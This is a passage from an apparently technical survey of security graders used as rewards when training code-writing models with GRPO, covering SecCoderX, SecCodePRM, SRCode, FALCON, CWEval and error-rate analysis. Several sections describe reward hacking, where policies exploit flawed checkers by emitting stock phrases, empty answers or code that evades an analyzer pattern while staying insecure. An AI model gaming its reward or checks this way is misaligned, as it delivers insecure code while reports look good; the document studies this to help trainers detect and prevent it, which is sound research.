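| ProSec | 56.6% | 89.2% | 68% |
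| R2Vul | 72.7% | 71.0% | 26% |

On PrimeVul, the grader flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 347 of the 435 patched ones, so a flag there is almost no evidence that a function is vulnerable. The grader does much better on R2Vul, but its reinforcement stage used other functions from that dataset.

The headline comparison hides this because it uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. SecCoderX's grader averages 67.90, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.34 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 65.09. On a set where half the functions are vulnerable, a grader that flags every function has a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. A policy could learn nothing from that grader because every program would get the same verdict. Wu and colleagues also use F1 to support their claim that analyzers are less accurate, but F1 penalizes tools that flag little.

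PrimeVul is a hard test because a vulnerable function and its patch may differ by one line. But the programs in a GRPO group can be nearly as similar, since they answer the same task, and the grader helps training only if it can distinguish between them. Mistakes in model-written code may be more obvious than those in mature C projects, which would help explain why such a weak grader still improved the policy.

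### What naming the weakness leaves out

Telling the grader which CWE type to look for lets it check for one fault instead of searching for any. This raised average precision from 53.97% to 59.37% and the detection rate from 78.84% to 81.20%.

Naming the expected weakness in the grader's prompt helps most when the policy makes that mistake. Given a task built from a path traversal fault (CWE-22), the policy might check the path correctly but then copy the visitor's file name into a web page without escaping it, which lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers. A grader that concentrates on path traversal could pass this program. SecCoderX's prompt partly guards against this by also telling the grader to list and examine other plausible weaknesses. But the prompts in the published tests always name the weakness recorded for the function, so the tests don't measure how often the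 grader finds a different one.

The grader gives only a single verdict. If it flags a program for an unrelated weakness, the policy loses the same reward as if it had made the expected mistake, and the reward doesn't show which of the two happened.

### Scores for parts of a program

A verdict on a whole program doesn't show which line caused it. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score a program step by step, where a step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. The model is built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and its training labels come from patches. The steps that a patch changed in the vulnerable function count as vulnerable, and all other steps, including every step in the patched function, count as secure.

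The score of a step is the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it runs from −1 to 1. To judge the whole program, the system takes a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}} .$$

Lower scores get more weight, and $\tau$ sets how much more. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 have a plain average of 0.37, but with $\tau = 1$ the weighted score is −0.14, so one bad step can outweigh two good ones.

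Scoring unfinished code lets a system abandon a bad attempt early, but some steps can't be judged until more code is written. Version D works out the real path, then compares it with the reports folder. When only the first of these steps has been written, the program could still become version D or a leaking function.

Yu and colleagues also found that the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's unpaired data average 1,508 tokens and the secure ones 342, so a model could score well by flagging long functions. Used as a reward, such a grader would teach a policy to write shorter code. They therefore excluded the unpaired functions and used pairs, whose two versions are about equally long.

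SecCodePRM's reported results are uneven. It judged 93.66% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly, compared with 12.94% for GPT-4 and, in a separate test, 37.8% for the graph-based detector described earlier. But its accuracy was 72% on SVEN, a smaller, human-labeled set. On PrimeVul it was also much worse at finding the faulty steps (F1 of 55.71) than at deciding which function was vulnerable (96.73). Overlap between training and test data, or an accidental cue in the pairs, could produce this pattern, so the independent comparison discussed with grader errors below matters more than the PrimeVul pair score.

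SecCodePRM can also choose among finished programs. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 20 candidates for each CWEval task, picking the one the model assigned the highest probability gave a working and secure program 32.65% of the time. Using SecCodePRM to choose raised this to 42.86%. A similar scorer with no security training reached 38.66%, so more than half the gain didn't depend on security training.

### Rewards for single tokens

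*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SRCode, a system that assigns security rewards to individual tokens. A teacher model with 480 billion parameters reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a defence, and each marked token receives a bonus of 0.2. If the teacher also finds a vulnerability, the system spreads a penalty evenly over all the tokens, because a missing check doesn't correspond to any particular token. The system adds the bonuses and any penalty to an ordinary reward from another model.

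SRCode would still reward version B's correct path check, whereas plain GRPO makes the check less likely along with the bad return line. However, the balance between bonus and penalty looks risky. The penalty is also capped at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, the bonus for a single defensive token cancels the penalty, and a program with a long, irrelevant check and one vulnerability gains much more from bonuses than it loses to the penalty.

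The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, in percent.

| Training | CWEval, C and C++: works and secure | CodeLMSec: no alert | CyberSecEval: secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Supervised only | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Supervised, then whole-program reward | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Supervised, then token rewards added | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

Quan and colleagues credit the finer reward for the improvement. But only the last version used the large teacher's judgement during reinforcement learning, while the version above it used the smaller reward model. Training another version with the teacher's verdict as one number per program would have shown how much the detail mattered. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, in which case the gain over the untrained model is five tasks.

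A related method needs no verdict during training. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark the places in 1,353 secure C and C++ functions where a programmer could easily have introduced a weakness. The model being trained writes its own continuation from each place, and training makes the original code more likely relative to that continuation. CodeLlama's security pass rate on Python tasks reached 75.8%, compared with 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published procedure doesn't check whether the model's continuation is insecure, so it can also push the model away from safe alternatives.

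The annotating model agreed closely with security experts about where the risks were (kappa 0.86). The model and the experts both started with a known CWE type and a secure function. The two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study had neither and agreed far less.

### General models as judges

A developer can ask a general model whether code is secure instead of training a grader. Wu and colleagues tested several, naming the CWE type for each. On PrimeVul, GPT-4.1 flagged 289 of the 435 vulnerable functions and, by the same calculation as before, 241 of the patched ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 367 vulnerable and 342 patched functions. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters flagged none of the vulnerable functions. These models differ more in how often they flag code than in how well they distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones.

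Language models did no better on unfinished code. Yu and colleagues asked seven open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, whether each step was vulnerable given the code before it. None scored an F1 above 26 on any of four datasets, while SecCodePRM scored between 24 and 90. Larger models were not consistently better. One model gave unusable answers for 83% of the steps in the SVEN dataset.

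These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and CREED's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that newer models can do more. Lunghi and colleagues' judge agreed with each of their two experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Blind spots that judge and policy share

A judge's average detection rate can overstate its value if the judge misses faults that the policy tends to write. Suppose half of a policy's insecure programs lack a path check and half lack a permission check, and the judge catches 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. Its overall detection rate is 80%. Once training has stopped the policy from omitting path checks, the judge catches only 65% of the insecure programs that remain.

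Such overlap is likely because models of the same family learn from much of the same code, so the judge may accept the same insecure patterns that the policy writes. In SecCoderX, a Qwen model grades two Qwen policies. SRCode's teacher and its main policy are both Qwen models, and SecCodePRM is a retrained copy of one of the models whose programs it ranks. A judge from another company would remove only part of the overlap. All three systems took training data from PrimeVul, so all three could fail to learn a kind of fault that PrimeVul lacks or mislabels. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the security knowledge of SRCode's teacher limits what their policy can learn.

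None of these studies measured the overlap. SecCoderX allows a comparison because CodeLlama comes from Meta and its grader from the Qwen family. If shared blind spots were the main limit, CodeLlama should have gained more than the Qwen policies. Its share of secure programs rose by 9 points on CyberSecEval, compared with 6 and 8 for the Qwen models, but by less than 1 point on CWEval, compared with 9 and 5. The models also differ in age and ability, so these results are weak evidence either way. A better test would train the same policy twice, using equally accurate judges from different families, and then attack the programs each version writes. Running the code also gives a judge different evidence. In FALCON, the judge reads a record of what the program did under attack instead of its source code.

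## Running attacks against the code

A grader can run a program on hostile input, rather than judge it from its text, and look for a forbidden effect, such as a reply that contains part of a private file. This requires an input that an attacker might send, a safe place to run the program, and a rule defining the forbidden effects.

The earlier test for names outside the reports folder came close to this. But it required a `ValueError`, so it rejected programs that refused the name in some other way. Testing for the forbidden effect itself avoids that problem:

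```python
def test_outside_file_stays_private():
    try:
        text = read_report("../config/keys.txt")
    except Exception:
        return
    assert "SECRET" not in text
```

The test setup puts the word `SECRET` in `keys.txt`. Version C, which has no path check, returns the file's contents and fails. D passes, and so does a version that raises `PermissionError`. E, which always returns an empty string, passes as well.

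### Sanitizers

Some forbidden effects don't show up in a program's output. When a C program reads past the end of an array, it often reads whatever bytes come next and keeps running, as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed. A sanitizer turns such errors into visible failures. The best-known, AddressSanitizer, is a compiler option that surrounds each array with forbidden zones and adds a check before each memory access. The program stops with an error report as soon as it touches a forbidden zone or memory it has already freed.

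A sanitizer works without any information about the program's purpose, because reading outside an array is a mistake in any C program. But it detects the bad access only when an input causes it. If a function overflows only on names longer than 255 characters and every test uses shorter names, the sanitizer reports nothing. It can also miss a read that skips past the guarded memory around an array and lands inside another array.

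### Hand-written security tests

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE types. Each task has functional tests and security tests. Security tests for out-of-bounds access run the program under AddressSanitizer, those for input that could keep a program running indefinitely set a time limit, and those for SQL injection examine what happened to the data.

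Each task also comes with at least two working reference solutions, one secure and one insecure. The security tests must accept the secure one and reject the insecure one. This guards against tests that fail their own reference solution, as most of the machine-written tests in Rajan's audit did.

The task descriptions also specify where data comes from, such as a redirect address supplied by a user, without mentioning security. This gives the model and the grader information about what an attacker could control, which most single-function tasks omit.

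These tests work no matter how the program is written. Peng and colleagues compared them with a CodeQL rule that looks for three unsafe ways of checking a web address. The rule missed two insecure functions that differed only slightly from the ones it caught, and it flagged a secure function.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from running CWEval on 32 models with 100 programs per task and no instruction to write secure code. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that passed the functional tests but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

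OpenAI's flagship models improved from 30% with GPT-4o to that 13%. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose more for Google's models than for any other family's. But the share that worked at all rose by about as much, from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the share that worked but were insecure fell by less than three points.

Path traversal, the fault in version C, remains common. For all the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least half of the working programs on path traversal tasks failed the security test. Almost every model also failed on log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by adding line breaks to a message.

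CWEval partly measures whether a model departs from the code it is given. In the tasks about unpacking archives, the C and C++ prompts include an example without a path check, and the models reproduced that example. The Go prompts have no such example, and most of the Go programs included a check. The Python tasks about reading YAML, a format for settings files, import an unsafe loader. About 80% of the working programs were insecure, mostly because they used that loader. The JavaScript YAML library is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs failed the security tests.

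Some of the improvement over time may not be real. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have entered their training data. It also tests several CWE types with only one or two tasks. Neither problem explains the remaining failures, since a model that had memorized the secure solutions would pass.

### Live exploits

CWEval calls a function directly, while *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) attacks a whole running web server. The benchmark combines 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks in six languages to make 392 tasks. Security experts wrote the exploits for each description and refined them against solutions written by people and by GPT-4o. The exploits use only the server's public interface, so they don't depend on the framework.

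After running its attacks, BaxBench also searches the application's database for passwords stored without proper protection. This flaw would matter if somebody stole the database, but no visitor could detect it from the server's replies.

In early 2025, Vero and colleagues tested 11 models and ran exploits against the programs they wrote. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote a working program that withstood every exploit in 35% of tasks. These models are now old. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached 38.9% without feedback in the study by Lunghi and colleagues, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it covers only 84 of the tasks.

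### From single functions to whole repositories

SecCodeBench-V2 is one of two newer benchmarks that test code inside larger projects. It has 98 tasks, most of them based on real vulnerabilities, and in each the model writes or repairs one function in a provided project. When Le and colleagues ran nine models on it without any security feedback, none wrote working and secure code for more than 24% of the Go tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 87.5% of the JavaScript tasks and 21% of the Go tasks.

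SusVibes has 186 tasks in existing Python repositories, covering 77 CWE types. The reference solutions change 172 lines on average, compared with 10 in CWEval, and a task may require edits to several files. The model works through a harness, which is software that lets it read files and run commands. Le and colleagues tested several models in three harnesses:

| Model and harness | Tasks meeting the functional criterion | Tasks meeting the security criterion |
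|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 93.01% | 28.49% |
| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 59.14% | 14.52% |
| GPT-5.4 in SWE-agent | 54.30% | 17.74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode | 91.94% | 19.35% |

With the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4 met the functional criterion on 173 tasks but the security criterion on only 53. Results varied greatly between harnesses, so neither figure measures GPT-5.4 alone.

A program can fail the security criterion while passing most of the security tests. In the OpenCode configuration, GPT-5.4's programs passed an average of 82.91% of the security tests for each task. The criterion applies to the whole task and allows only a limited number of failures, which varies by task. A strict criterion makes sense because an attacker needs only one way in, but a single faulty or overly strict test can then cause a secure program to fail.

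### Programs that pass an analyzer and fail an attack

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) measured how often programs without analyzer alerts contain faults that an attack can demonstrate. Bandit and Semgrep raised no alert on 654 of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, read those 654 files and proposed 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of them. The same model then wrote attacks, ran them in an isolated container and judged the results. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five such attempts confirmed it.

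The attacks confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.69% of the files without alerts. Counting partial evidence raises the number to 95 files (14.53%).

One model both proposed the weaknesses and confirmed them, so a mistake about what counts as a weakness could pass through both stages. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and no person checked the verdicts. The model confirmed all 29 cases it had flagged for predictable random numbers, for example. Running such a program can show that an attacker could predict its numbers, but whether that matters depends on what the numbers are used for, because predictable numbers are dangerous in a password-reset link but harmless in a program that picks a background colour.

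The 12.69% is also not a rate for ordinary code, because RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky programs, supplied 88% of the confirmations. In SecurityEval, a hand-made set of programming tasks, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The true number of exploitable files could be higher, because the pipeline never attacked the 419 files in which the model suspected nothing, and some attacks may have failed only because the container had no network access.

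The method is expensive. The two analyzers took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 files, while the model stages took nearly 29 hours.

### How FALCON attacks a program

People wrote the attacks in CWEval and BaxBench for fixed tasks. A grader for new code has to find its own. FALCON, the attack-based grader built by Le and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Propose. A language model reads the task and the changed code, then writes five to ten short scripts for each changed function or class. Each script calls the code with hostile input or in a prepared environment and records what happens. It doesn't specify what should happen.
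2. Screen. A check rejects scripts that replace the code under test or perform the dangerous operation themselves.
3. Run. FALCON runs the remaining scripts in a sandbox and records a trace of inputs, results, errors, side effects and function calls. It discards a trace unless the calls show that the code under test produced the effect.
4. Judge. A crash rule looks for memory errors. Then 21 detectors look for the visible effects of particular weaknesses, such as a command that contains the attacker's text. A further rule clears traces with nothing suspicious in them. If the case is still open, a language model reads the trace, without seeing the code.

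If any trace shows a violation, the verdict is "insecure". If at least one valid attack ran and none showed a violation, the verdict is "secure". If no valid attack ran, the verdict is "no evidence".

For the file-reading task, a script could place a file containing a unique marker outside the reports folder and request it through `read_report`. C returns the marker, and the record of calls shows that `read_report` opened the file. The detector for path traversal therefore returns "insecure", without having to work out how `os.path.join` treats the name. All five versions would fare as follows:

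| Version | What the trace shows | Verdict | Security result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing colon | no call, because Python can't load the file | no evidence | 1 |
| B: returns only the first line | the function refuses the name | secure | 1 |
| C: leaks files | the marker in the result | insecure | 0 |
| D: works and rejects such names | the function refuses the name | secure | 1 |
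| E: always returns an empty string | an empty result | secure | 1 |

The checks in steps 2 and 3 protect D from badly written scripts. Such a script might open the planted file itself and print the marker, which would look like a leak whichever version of the code it was testing. On SusVibes, the checks rejected 11.39% of 24,515 scripts, mostly because the trace did not show that the tested code had caused the effect. For languages other than Python, the screening step relies on text patterns and can miss an unusual substitution.

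Running the code doesn't remove the need for an adversary model. FALCON's script calls the changed function directly, in place of its usual caller. If C belonged to the nightly job, where the file names are fixed, the same script would still produce the marker and the verdict "insecure". BaxBench avoids this because its exploits must enter through the server's public interface. FALCON's detectors also cover a limited set of effects. None compares response times, for example, so they would miss the timing leak that reveals whether a confidential report exists.

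### Judging a trace instead of source code

A judge that reads a trace instead of source code only has to decide whether one recorded run broke a rule, not imagine what the program might do on any input. Le and colleagues compared the two tasks on code written by three models, using CWEval's own test inputs, whose correct labels were known. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Grader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
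|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on source code | 33.58 | 17.95 | 56.68 |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 71.95 | 50.43 | 61.16 |
| GPT-5.2 on traces | 99.82 | 23.92 | 87.99 |
| FALCON's crash rule | 68.34 | 2.16 | 83.05 |
| crash rule and 21 detectors | 97.38 | 2.33 | 97.54 |
| the same, with GPT-5.2 for open cases | 99.80 | 2.73 | 98.58 |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about half of the secure cases when it read source code and about a quarter when it read traces. The fixed rules did better still. Adding GPT-5.2 for the cases the rules left unsettled reduced misses but slightly increased false alarms. The full system cost about one-fourteenth as much as having GPT-5.2 read the source code, because the fixed rules settled most cases without a model.

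These figures measure how well a grader recognizes a violation when given an input that triggers one, not how often FALCON finds an unknown attack. A grader could score 100% here and still miss every fault in a new program if its own scripts never triggered one.

The crash rule caught 68% of the insecure cases, which is also hard to explain because many of CWEval's weaknesses, such as log injection, don't crash a program. If the traces recorded a failed CWEval security test as a crash, the correct label would have leaked into the evidence. Le and colleagues don't break the result down by weakness, so it is unclear whether this happened.

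### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a program is insecure against an attacker who can do what the attack did, provided that the grader read the effect correctly. A failed search proves much less, because a different input might have worked. Suppose a share $\pi$ of programs is insecure and the search finds an attack against a share $d$ of those. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a program is insecure after a failed search is

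$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)} .$$

If 40% of programs are insecure and the search finds half of them, a program that survives still has a 25% chance of being insecure. If the search finds 90%, the chance falls to about 6%. The reliability of a "secure" grade therefore depends on $d$, the share of insecure programs the search finds, which is hard to know for code whose faults nobody has catalogued.

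The verdict depends on how many attack scripts are run. In another experiment, Le and colleagues varied the number of scripts they ran against GPT-5.4's solutions to the CWEval tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which FALCON flagged at least one attack.

| Scripts requested per task | GPT-5.4 as attacker | GPT-OSS-20B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 14.3% |
| 2–5 | 26.9% | 14.3% |
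| 5–10 | 36.1% | 16.8% |
| 10–20 | 40.3% | 16.8% |

With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the number of tasks flagged rose from 24 at the smallest budget to 48 at the largest, and was still rising there. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B soon stopped finding more. Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for did not help, and naming the wrong one reduced its success from 26.9% to 16.8%.

Some of the extra flags may be false alarms. One flagged trace is enough to make a program "insecure", so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of scripts. If each of $n$ scripts has an independent false alarm rate $f$, a secure program gets flagged with probability

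$$1 - (1-f)^n .$$

At FALCON's measured false alarm rate of 2.73% per script, at least one of 15 scripts would flag a secure program about 34% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably lower, since mistakes are likely to cluster on the same programs. Still, a developer who adds scripts to improve detection also needs to check the false alarm rate for whole programs.

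### Why training rewards "no evidence"

FALCON keeps "no evidence" separate from "secure" in its verdicts, but in training both earn the full security reward. Le and colleagues chose this to avoid penalizing correct code, because such penalties could teach the policy to add needless defences that break its programs. Suppose every script for version D fails because of a mistake in the script's setup. If "no evidence" scored 0, D would receive half the total reward, the same as C, although D is both correct and secure.

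For the same reason, training used only the fixed rules, with the language model judge switched off. A trace that those rules can't settle also earns full security reward. Every penalty therefore comes from a recorded event that a fixed rule flagged, though the rule may be wrong.

However, a program can receive the security reward even if no valid attack was run against it. Version A receives it because it can't run at all. The functional half of the reward limits this problem, since A fails the functional tests, but it doesn't help when a program works and the attack scripts don't exercise its vulnerable part.

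Fixed scripts add to the risk. Writing new attacks at every training step would have taken a lot of compute, so the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B wrote one set per task in advance, after reading the untrained policy's solutions. As the policy's code changes during training, some of those scripts may no longer reach the weak code, and the policy is then rewarded for security that wasn't tested. The policy could also learn to block only the inputs in the scripts. Le and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest writing new scripts periodically during training.

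## What grader errors do to a model in training

A simple reward shows how much a grader's misses and false alarms matter in training. Suppose a program earns 1 if the grader raises no flag and 0 if it does. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. A secure program then earns $1-f$ on average and an insecure one earns $1-d$, so the secure program's lead is

$$(1-f)-(1-d) = d-f .$$

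GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. In a large group where a share $s$ of the programs is secure, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{secure}} = (1-s)(d-f), \qquad A_{\text{insecure}} = -s(d-f).$$

Both are proportional to $d-f$. If the two rates are equal, training does not, on average, push the model towards secure code, however many flaws the grader finds. If the false alarm rate is higher, training favours insecure code.

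The error rates that Le and colleagues measured on CWEval give these differences:

| Grader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | $d-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on source code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 on traces | 99.82% | 23.92% | 0.76 |
| FALCON's fixed rules on traces | 97.38% | 2.33% | 0.95 |

GPT-5.2 detects more than twice as many insecure cases as CodeQL when both are given source code, but its false alarms offset most of that lead. The figures for traces are optimistic because they depend on having an input that triggers the fault. If FALCON's own scripts triggered the fault in only half of the insecure programs, its 0.95 figure would fall to about 0.46, even if false alarms did not increase.

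Some of the graders in earlier sections pass secure programs at almost the same rate as insecure ones. For Bandit and Semgrep together on DeepSeek's working BaxBench programs, the pass rate for secure programs minus the rate for insecure ones is −0.03, so rewarding programs without alerts would slightly favour the insecure ones. For SecCoderX's trained grader, the difference is about 0.45 on R2Vul but about 0.01 on PrimeVul.

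### Random errors

Statisticians call $d-f$ Youden's index and write it as $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to predict the course of GRPO training. In their simplest model, the policy writes either a good program or a bad one, and $p$ is the probability of a bad one. It changes over time as

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, even slightly, bad programs eventually disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, bad programs take over. In this model, noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

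The delay can still be long. Late in training, $p$ is roughly $\sqrt{f(1-f)}/(\eta J t)$ after time $t$. With the rates in the table, reaching the same low share of insecure programs would take about 15 times as many updates with CodeQL as with FALCON's fixed rules. The model also assumes the policy occasionally writes a good program, since otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python and flipping some test verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, but runs with the same $J$ could end with different scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two of these runs with $J = 0.3$. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most of them accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without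 noise. If security graders behave the same way, misses do somewhat more harm than false alarms at the same $J$.

Neither noisy run reached 20.8, because slower learning means a lower score when training stops at a fixed point. More compute may not close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports adding random errors while training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The accuracy gap persisted even when the models wrote many more answers per question. A penalty for drifting from the starting model may contribute to such gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with that penalty settles at an intermediate point that depends on $J$.

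Tolerance for noise also varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

A trainer who knows both error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a corrected reward. For a security grader it is

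$$\hat r = \frac{r-(1-d)}{d-f},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a program without a flag and 0 otherwise. With CodeQL's rates, an unflagged program gets 2.15 and a flagged one gets −4.25. These values average to exactly 1 for secure programs and 0 for insecure ones. However, one verdict now changes the reward by 6.4 instead of 1, so a few unlucky verdicts can have a large effect. The trainer also has to apply the correction after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

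Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects good answers. They estimate this rate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second model. Gupta and Joshi report that the gain with real verifiers is 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is good. CodeQL doesn't meet this assumption, because it never flags some kinds of insecure program. The corrected reward gives these programs 2.15, the same as every other unflagged program.

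### Systematic errors

A static analyzer with fixed rules makes the same mistake every time it checks the same program. Suppose a policy's output starts out like this:

- 20% secure programs
- 50% insecure programs that the grader flags
- 30% insecure programs that the grader doesn't flag

Out of 100 programs, 80 of them insecure, the grader flags 50 of the insecure ones and none of the secure ones. Its detection rate is 62.5% and its $J$ is 0.625. If training rewards only unflagged programs until the flagged ones disappear, and the rest keep their proportions, the policy ends up writing 40% secure and 60% insecure programs. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1, while the detection rate falls to zero. The grader then gives GRPO no further training signal, because every program gets the same reward.

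The result is very different if the grader has the same error rates but misses at random, so that every insecure program has a 37.5% chance of going unflagged. The next table assumes that each round of training multiplies a program's share of the output by its chance of going unflagged, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Secure programs, systematic misses | Secure programs, random misses |
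|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 93% |

These graders would look the same in a test before training and in the results of the first round. Even 40% may be optimistic for the systematic grader. In the model by Rad and colleagues, when GRPO rewards several programs equally, the one that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If the 30% were all copies of one insecure program and the 20% were all copies of one secure program, the insecure program would tend to replace the secure one.

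Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic grader errors in a controlled experiment. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums with decimal numbers, whose answers a simple program can check, and added specific mistakes to the checker.

| Mistake added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| rejects correct answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
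| rejects every answer in English | much slower learning, then recovery |
| accepts answers close to the right one | stalls at a lower level |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stalls at a lower level |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | collapses to nearly zero |

The models learned to avoid the wrongful rejections. When the checker rejected English, for example, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. Wrongful acceptances did more harm because they gave the models an easier way to earn the reward.

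The words "Certainly" and "Python" had different effects because of the text that came with them. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary, mostly correct calculation, while "Python" led the model to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the damage depends mainly on how common the rewarded habit is at the start and whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

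Security graders can reward habits that are compatible with doing the task as well as habits that conflict with it. With the Semgrep pattern shown earlier, a policy could earn the reward by joining and opening the path on separate lines. Version C would still work, but it would also still leak files. Rewarding empty programs, as REAL's detector did in an early experiment, has a worse effect because a model can't do the task by writing nothing.

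A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. In one comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the true value. Another accepted them on only one side, so it initially made fewer mistakes. But the models trained with the one-sided checker did worse, probably because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

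Occasional use of an accurate verifier helped. When it was used on every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. A trainer could try the same approach with a lightweight analyzer on most steps and a more compute-intensive attack-based grader on some, although Egashira and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic.

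Verifiers with naturally occurring faults have produced similar failures. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judge tended to accept answers that began with stock phrases, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. This would explain why the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment did so little damage.

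The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The conclusion still fits what happens with a fixed analyzer, and it means a grader's accuracy before training can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In the example above, these measurements would show the detection rate falling from 62.5% to zero.

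### Averaging or multiplying function and security

REAL, SecureCodeRL and FALCON all add a functional reward to a security reward. Multiplying the two instead would differently treat programs that meet only one requirement. The table compares versions C, D and E, assuming E fails every test. The last two columns give average rewards, calculated with CodeQL's error rates from CWEval.

| Program | Average, perfect grader | Product, perfect grader | Average, CodeQL's errors | Product, CodeQL's errors |
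|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: works but leaks files | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| D: works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| E: always returns an empty string | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

With a perfect grader, averaging gives C and E half the reward each, although the user wants neither. Multiplying gives them no reward and matches the functional-and-secure rate more closely.

But partial credit can be useful early in training. Suppose a group contains C, E and two programs that fail both checks. Averaging gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the policy moves towards programs that meet at least one requirement. Multiplying gives four zeros, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. All-or-nothing test rewards already leave many groups without a signal, and also requiring a clean security verdict makes full reward even rarer.

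Multiplying also makes false alarms more harmful. A false alarm on D removes half its reward under averaging and all of it under multiplication, which leaves D with the same reward as a program that does nothing. So multiplication is better suited to a grader with few false alarms and a policy that already writes some working, secure programs. A trainer could begin with the average and switch to the product later.

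Neither formula helps with a systematic miss. If the grader never flags C, then C earns the same as D either way.

### Four kinds of feedback in a repair loop

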